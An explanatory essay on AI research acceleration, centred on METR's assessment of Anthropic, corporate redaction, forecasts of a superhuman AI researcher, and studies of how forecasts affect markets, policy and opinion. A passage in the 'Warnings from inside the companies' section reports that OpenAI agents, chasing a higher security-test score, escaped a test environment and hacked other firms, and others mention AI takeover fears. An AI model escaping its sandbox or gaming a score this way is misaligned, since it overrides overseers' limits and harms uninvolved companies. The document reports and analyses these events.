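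METR then got a much closer look at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The evaluators did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

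METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the assessment team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applied to well-specified tasks, where a tester can define success exactly. It is less informative about open-ended work, such as choosing a research question.

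The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests so researchers can compare old and new models on one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on it rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
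| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the method, such as the assumed difficulty of the test questions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR found most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

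METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told the evaluators that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more of them.

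In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave little weight to this estimate. Even if the estimate were accurate, an experiment that takes an hour to program may still wait weeks for computing power, and people may learn nothing from it.

AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary is fair, but it omits the range and the fact that the finding covers only well-specified tasks, much as the title "AI 2027" omitted its authors' median forecasts.

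### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where it had relied on redacted evidence and describe some of that evidence, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

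These terms still gave METR more freedom than an earlier agreement had. Under that agreement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. The company did not use the veto or redact anything.

The study also showed how much a company's public and private accounts can differ. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader might have guessed 1.3 or 1.5 from that. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 "plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97.

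The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is the kind of mechanism concern that the MIRI employee raised in 2019, and it is plausible here because rivals could copy whatever had sped up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive, and it benefits commercially from secrecy.

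Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that even a good reason not to publish the report would not justify withholding it from a committee that could read it in private.

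Byrne's distinction is sound, because Anthropic's stated fear is that competitors will learn its methods, and MPs don't build AI models. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, or about other countries' parliaments making the same request. It could address the worry about leaks by letting a few MPs and an expert adviser read the report in a secure room. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

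### A superhuman researcher in 2027?

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, their term for AI that outperforms the best human research team, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down substantially. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had reported in August that their timelines had barely changed. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, had then given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

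The forecasters converted METR's estimates into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. One simple calculation gives the same figure. If the total pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a multiplicative scale, AI's contribution is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

Even Kokotajlo's version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. The speed-up also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario.

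They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
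| Run the full model, keeping only futures that match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 |

The last method uses a model that simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how research works. The team discarded the futures in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, then looked at when the superhuman researcher arrived in the rest. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right and only its settings were off. If the model is missing something important, the remaining futures may match the 1.7 figure by accident and be little help in predicting 2027. The team looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required the futures to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later.

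The forecast also depends on METR's central figures, which could easily be wrong. The calculation above gives quite different results with other values that METR considered plausible or nearly plausible.

| Total pace | AI's contribution if its share is 50% | AI's contribution if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

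According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the true figure was 1.2, Greenblatt was right and the forecasters had much less reason to move their dates, but if it was 2.4, they probably didn't move them far enough.

### How much can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check the forecasters' arithmetic, dispute their model and try other values for METR's estimates. They can also see the scores of some unreleased models in METR's chart. These scores matter a lot because someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump rather than permanently sped up its progress.

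But the public scores are compatible with anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR narrowed this range partly with evidence that Anthropic redacted, including the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that could stop research from speeding up further. That analysis matters even more for a forecast for 2027 than for an estimate for October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the hidden case was stronger than the public one, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

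Here METR fills the role of Carol, the trusted person Jessica Taylor wanted to read secret reasons and report on them. Readers of MIRI's forecasts had nobody like this. METR can confirm that the evidence exists and that it takes the evidence seriously, but readers still can't check METR's interpretation for mistakes.

The agreement between the five methods is also less reassuring than it looks, because most of them use numbers from Anthropic or its staff. If the company's data exaggerates how much AI helps, several of the estimates will be too early for the same reason.

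It also may not be obvious in 2027 whether the forecast has come true, because the milestone concerns which researchers a company would rather have, and the company would know that first. Outsiders would need continuing disclosure both to make the prediction and to check whether it was right.

Many forecasters revised their predicted dates after METR's report anyway. Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2023 for sharing more about what AI agents could do, now thought AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano called for a pause until security and control were much better. Many others remained sceptical.

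### What companies could disclose

Companies could regularly publish when they expect to automate their research and how much AI has already sped it up. A single figure such as "1.97 times" would hardly help anyone train a model, although rivals would learn from it that automation is worth paying for. Publishing exact scores for unreleased AI models is riskier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, such information about rivals made close contests more dangerous, though it could make them safer in the later model that allows for luck. Companies would also have to agree on what to measure, or each could choose the most flattering number.

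In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argued that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. Cotra had moved to METR since writing her 2020 report on timelines. She thinks companies need detailed descriptions of one another's safety methods to copy them, and that they learn about these methods mostly from public documents. Outside scientists also stand to gain less from fast progress than employees do. If evaluators have to show their evidence, a company can't easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

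A description detailed enough for a rival to copy a safety method may also reveal how the company trains its models. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some details. An evaluator who works inside several companies could also accidentally carry secrets between them, and each extra person with access is another target for spies.

Others doubt that evaluators inside a company can stay independent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that banks accept resident supervisors because the law requires it. He expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid staff to apply for jobs at the company, and compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with its client Enron. He also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small to be a real check on Anthropic and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give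 it. METR's conclusion about the warning threshold counts somewhat against this argument, since it contradicted Anthropic on an important point. But Anthropic could still decline requests for data unless evaluators had a legal right of access.

**Protection for whistleblowers.** Employees may know that a public statement is misleading when no evaluator does. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise never to criticise the company and expected to lose his shares as a result. California's SB 53 now bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers, but it does not give those staff a general right to tell the public.

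That limit answers a real objection, since the unilateralist's curse becomes severe with thousands of employees. A company that fears leaks may also tell fewer of its staff what it is doing. Reporting to a regulator avoids most of the unilateralist's curse, provided the regulator understands the report and is willing to act. It would not help in Kokotajlo's scenario, where the president is already in on the secret.

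*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, proposes that companies reveal everything except their model weights. Outsiders could then check almost any claim a company made about its progress. But they could also read its training methods, and a state with enough chips could use those methods to train its own model. Disclosure would also narrow the gaps between laboratories, which was Bostrom's main worry about open science in 2017.

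Lifland and colleagues defend their proposal partly by arguing that secrecy is already failing. They think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the weights too. The proposal is also part of a plan for an international agreement. A published recipe would do less damage if the agreement limited how fast anyone could train new models, but nobody could take the recipe back if the agreement broke down after publication.

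### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents had been trying to get a higher score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the company had paused its own training.

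A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the effort, saying in a statement that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up its own development so much that the world would have to set a pace for it (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

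The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their letter was still useful to the public because it showed that more than a thousand people who could see the companies' work thought a slowdown might be needed, though it did not include the evidence that had convinced them.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and thought both cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). The post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

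Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend), shared some of Coxon's concerns. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), he conceded that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful AI. His remark is important even without a date, because an official who already believed that superintelligence might be close would also want to know that one of the companies building it did not yet know how to control it.

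Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over computers across the whole internet. He committed Anthropic to bringing in evaluators with access similar to employees', and asked democratic countries, and later the whole world, to coordinate on the rest.

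Amodei thought the pause that others had proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law with risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still opposed stopping development, which he considered infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

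### "Criti-hype" and regulatory capture

Some critics saw these warnings as advertising. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's most inflated claims but responds with fear instead of hope. For example, he criticised the idea that social media companies can control people's behaviour, which critics had largely taken from the companies' own marketing. Vinsel thought such criticism helps the companies by making their products seem more powerful, and draws attention away from ordinary harms. He added that critics benefit too, because a more frightening technology brings them more readers and research money.

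In 2026 the technology critic Paris Marx and the writer Ioan Marc Jones made versions of this charge about AI warnings. The charge has some merit when the only evidence is an executive's word. An executive who says his company's next product could overpower humanity is also telling investors that it will be extremely capable, and a journalist who repeats the warning without checking it spreads both messages.

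The charge fits METR's report less well, because Vinsel objected to critics who don't check a company's claims, and METR spent eleven weeks checking them. METR had to use Anthropic's data, not all of which is public, so the critics can still reasonably complain about secrecy. That complaint is a reason to demand more disclosure, but it doesn't show that AI isn't speeding up research.

Gary Marcus has long supported AI regulation while arguing that companies exaggerate how close they are to AGI. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause and told the US Senate that AI needed a regulator. Someone can reject a short timeline and still want strict rules, for example because unreliable systems are already in wide use. This combination of views makes Marcus hard to place in a dispute between people who fear powerful AI and people who think the fear is marketing.

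Critics also accuse AI companies of wanting regulation because they would help to write it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf, who is much less friendly to the industry, had made a similar case in September. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that all of his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. A rule that requires every company to do what Anthropic already does would burden Anthropic very little, and a speed limit may help whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering, and that the company was preparing for it by telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

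Defenders reply that many of the people giving these warnings asked for limits on their own industry, and companies don't usually advertise a product by asking that the government be able to stop it. This is a fair point against the claim that the warnings are only hype. It is weaker against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can sincerely want limits and still prefer the ones that hurt its rivals most. A company also gives up little by asking for limits until a government imposes them.

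Actions that require the speaker to give something up are better evidence. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due to vest, and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's value. He is therefore unlikely to have spoken out to profit from those shares, though he could still be mistaken about the danger. Cotra noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written question from an MP, also refers to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next leading model. A company can lose customers by delaying a release, but it risks less if it is well ahead, and its staff can still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

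The critics have interests too. Sacks is a technology investor, and many AI investors would benefit from light regulation. Writers known for doubting the technology industry may lose readers if they say its boldest claims were right. These interests don't make the critics' arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's plans to sell shares don't show that its research isn't speeding up.

A company can also have incentives both to overstate and to understate what its AI can do. In August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to make its AI sound as powerful as possible. It was also close to a warning threshold in its safety policy, which gave it a reason to report a low figure for the speed-up. It publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", although its private estimates would have supported a stronger description.

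## Measured effects on money, policy and opinion

Advocates of silence predict that investors and governments will respond to a short timeline by funding faster development, while advocates of openness predict that officials and voters will respond with precautions. Economists and political scientists have tested parts of both predictions, but hardly any of their studies varied the forecast, so most of the results bear on the dispute only indirectly.

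### Spending before and after the famous forecasts

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta own many of the data centres that American AI runs on. Their accounts give a rough measure of AI investment, though the totals also cover warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing.

| Year | Capital spending by the four | Product release | Forecast or warning | Large OpenAI deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
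| 2022 | About $150 billion | ChatGPT (November) | Cotra moves her median to about 2040 | |
| 2023 | About $150 billion | GPT-4 (March) | Pause letter (March), extinction statement (May) | Microsoft, reportedly $10 billion (January) |
| 2024 | About $230 billion | o1-preview (September) | "Situational Awareness" (June) | $6.6 billion (October) |
| 2025 | About $400 billion | GPT-5 (August) | "AI 2027" (April) | $40 billion (March) |

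Spending hardly changed in 2023, when warnings about AI made headlines around the world. Amazon was cutting back on warehouses that year, which offset some growth in data centre spending. Spending rose steeply in 2024 and 2025.

"AI 2027" can't have caused most of the 2025 increase. By early February, the four companies had told investors that they planned to spend about $320 billion that year, and OpenAI announced its $40 billion round three days before the scenario appeared. "Situational Awareness" came out before both announcements, so the dates don't rule it out as a cause, but several of the companies were already raising their budgets in spring 2024, before it was published.

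Products are a more likely cause of investment in AI companies than essays. Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI less than two months after ChatGPT's release, though it had been backing the company since 2019. Later investors could also look at sales, which were enough to make the companies attractive without a forecast of AGI. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. An investor in early 2023 had much less evidence and must have relied on somebody's prediction, quite possibly the company's own.

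### What bond markets seem to believe

If investors expected AGI soon, government bonds ought to show it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that short timelines should push up real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. In the simplest version of the theory,

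real interest rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × growth + yearly chance of extinction,

where *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer.

Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If *γ* is 1 and investors who had expected 2% growth became certain of 30%, the real interest rate would rise by 28 percentage points. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add one percentage point. Either expectation therefore raises real rates, but the effect on share prices is ambiguous, so share prices are a poor guide to timelines.

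In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong. The paper tests the theory with inflation-linked bonds from four countries and professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries. Higher real rates were associated with faster growth, as the theory requires, but no country in the data has ever grown at close to 30%.

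Both possibilities are a problem for the case for silence, which assumes that investors who hear a credible short timeline will believe it. Bond investors as a group apparently had not believed it. But a few believers with a lot of money are enough for a race, and they may not buy many bonds. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

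*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), in its July 2026 version, studies how bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

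To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of fake release dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and measured the change in yields around them. In a second test, they kept the real release dates and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values here are adjusted for testing many bonds at once.

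| Period around each release | p-value, fake dates | p-value, shifted yields |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trading days either side | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| 30 trading days either side | 0.132 | 0.150 |

This is decent evidence for the shorter period and weak evidence for the longer one. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus brought forward their median date for general AI. Around the other 13, the falls were smaller, and Andrews and Farboodi couldn't distinguish them from chance.

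The direction is surprising because the formula predicts a rise. Taken at face value, with *γ* set at 2, the result implies that the average release lowered investors' expectations of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by twice that. It would be odd for investors to respond this way to news that AI was advancing faster.

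Economists have suggested other explanations. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in such a model, AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets and leaves the households that set the price of safe bonds worse off. Howard Kung and colleagues propose that AI growth would make US government debt safer by improving the government's finances, an idea behind The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. However, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download.

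Investors probably react to AI news, but economists can't yet say what investors conclude from it. If Maresca is right, low interest rates are much weaker evidence of long timelines than Chow and colleagues thought.

None of this evidence can isolate the effect of one essay. Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 events to find a pattern that other news would have hidden in any single case. "AI 2027" appeared on 3 April 2025, between the releases of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, and one day after President Trump announced tariffs that shook the bond market. "Situational Awareness" came out about three weeks after GPT-4o and two weeks before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A similar study of forecasts would need dozens of them, published at times unrelated to model releases.

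It would also have to track both money and beliefs. Bond yields could move because millions of investors had changed their minds slightly, even if no extra money reached an AI company. A single billionaire who read an essay and funded a laboratory would speed up development without a detectable effect on bond yields.

### Which policies cited a date

American politicians and executives were talking about an AI race with China before short timelines became popular in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of falling behind China to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018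 Mark Zuckerberg made an argument that didn't depend on any view about AGI when he warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

The best case for a short timeline having shaped policy comes from the Biden administration. By Transformer's account, three ideas spread among officials after ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together they supported using advanced chips as a chokepoint to slow China down. But the administration had announced its first sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. A forecast may have strengthened the policy without having started it. (Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, also paid for two of the research groups that influenced these officials.)

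Under President Trump, the argument about a race persisted after belief in imminent AGI had faded. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called that belief "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 nevertheless opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and it calls for fewer regulations and faster construction of data centres.

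Opponents of regulation had already used the AI race as an argument. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who contrasted American innovation with "European-style regulations" when he announced a hearing that year.

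In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. She now expected it in 2026. She used this change to argue for a budget that could respond faster to events, not for AI safeguards or a push to build AGI.

| Case | Was a short timeline a stated reason? | Main direction |
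|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, from October 2022 | Not at first, though officials later reasoned this way | Slow China |
| US-China Commission's AGI proposal, November 2024 | No, it named no year | Faster development |
| Von der Leyen's speech, May 2025 | Yes | A more flexible budget |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No, it argued from a race | Faster development |

The two American documents that pushed hardest for speed cited no date, so their content could have been much the same even if every forecaster had kept quiet. This somewhat weakens the case for silence, although forecasts may have indirectly helped make the race seem urgent.

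The case for openness is no better supported. None of these governments adopted a safeguard on the stated ground that AGI was near. Official texts are an imperfect guide, because ministers act on private briefings and laws rarely list the essays that influenced them. For the same reason, it is hard to tell what effect Aschenbrenner's essay had in Washington.

### Telling people that AGI is near

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang directly tested the effect of a forecast's date. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, with the year given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth group got no forecast.

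UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises the results, which were mostly null. Earlier dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change what people wanted the government to do.

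UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, when the forecasts were considered separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a claim that disruption was imminent. If so, a forecaster who gives an early date may lose part of the audience before anyone can tell whether the date was right.

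Despite the null result, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly a sixth of a standard deviation most of the time. The experiment also concerned jobs and did not ask participants about a pause, a treaty or compulsory safety tests. In March 2024, "2026" probably sounded less plausible than an equally near date would now.

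Still, this is the most direct evidence available on the argument from preparation, and it is discouraging. Assumption (2) of that argument was that people who learn the date will act on it, but these people wanted the same policies as everyone else after learning it. Officials might respond differently, since planning for events a few years away is part of their job.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) tested whether talk of an AI race makes the public want one, as some fear. In a sample of 2,000 American adults, some read a short article in which a security official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning in which Stephen Hawking appealed to the good of all humanity. A control group read no article.

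The nationalist message did not noticeably increase support for military AI, and Hawking's appeal also had little effect. But GovAI reports that Musk's warning lowered agreement with investing in military AI by 27%. This result deserves some caution because only one of several messages worked, and it isn't obvious why Musk's warning did and Hawking's didn't.

Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies. Of those who wanted cooperation with China, 29% also wanted more investment in military AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a similar mix of views in a 2025 poll of 2,299 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, and a majority also wanted America to keep its lead.

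**Distraction from present harms.** Critics such as the AI Now Institute say that talk of AGI draws attention away from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim on 10,800 people in three experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

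The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, stayed higher than concern about extinction.

The experiments gave mixed results on whether headlines about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. In the first, the headlines slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the importance people gave to those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

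The experiments measured what readers thought a few minutes after seeing headlines. The critics are mostly concerned with legislators, journalists and donors, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between two problems even if both worry them equally. The headlines also didn't vary how soon the catastrophe would come, so the experiments didn't test the effect of timelines.

Longer exposure may have larger effects. At a Harvard book talk on AI and extinction, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and it is unclear how long the change lasted. After testing messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talking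 about extinction is a poor way to mobilise the public, and that talking about jobs, relationships and mental health works better.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academic researchers, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". He then randomly assigned each of them one of four texts, including an extract from "Situational Awareness". Only about 28 people read each text, too few to detect a modest difference between the texts' effects. Only about one in ten of the people he invited took part.

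In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a set that put safety ahead of innovation, and those who thought AI was risky preferred safety more strongly. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that Americans who saw more risk were more supportive of slowing or banning advanced AI.

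Neither study shows that a short timeline would create this support. Both compare people who already saw more or less risk, and those people may differ in many other ways. Menon and Zhang changed the forecast and found no change in policy preferences. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in most of the countries preferred international rules to national ones. But a treaty would most need the support of the American and Chinese publics, and Americans had no clear preference while the Chinese preferred national rules.

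### Who was wrong about the pace of progress

People who warn against publishing short timelines often fear that the forecasts will fail and discredit everyone concerned about AI. In October 2026, Todd compared several groups of forecasters over the same 18 months. Almost all of them had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

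| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
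| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | "AI 2027": $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to formally validate the result. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

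Heads of AI companies were the main group that predicted progress too early, and only by a little. Todd says a reader would have done well to take what they predicted for the next six months and expect it in six to 18 months. This roughly fits Jessica Taylor's argument about incentives, but the exaggeration was much smaller than the word "scam" suggests. Todd also counts "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts, despite later revisions to its authors' medians.

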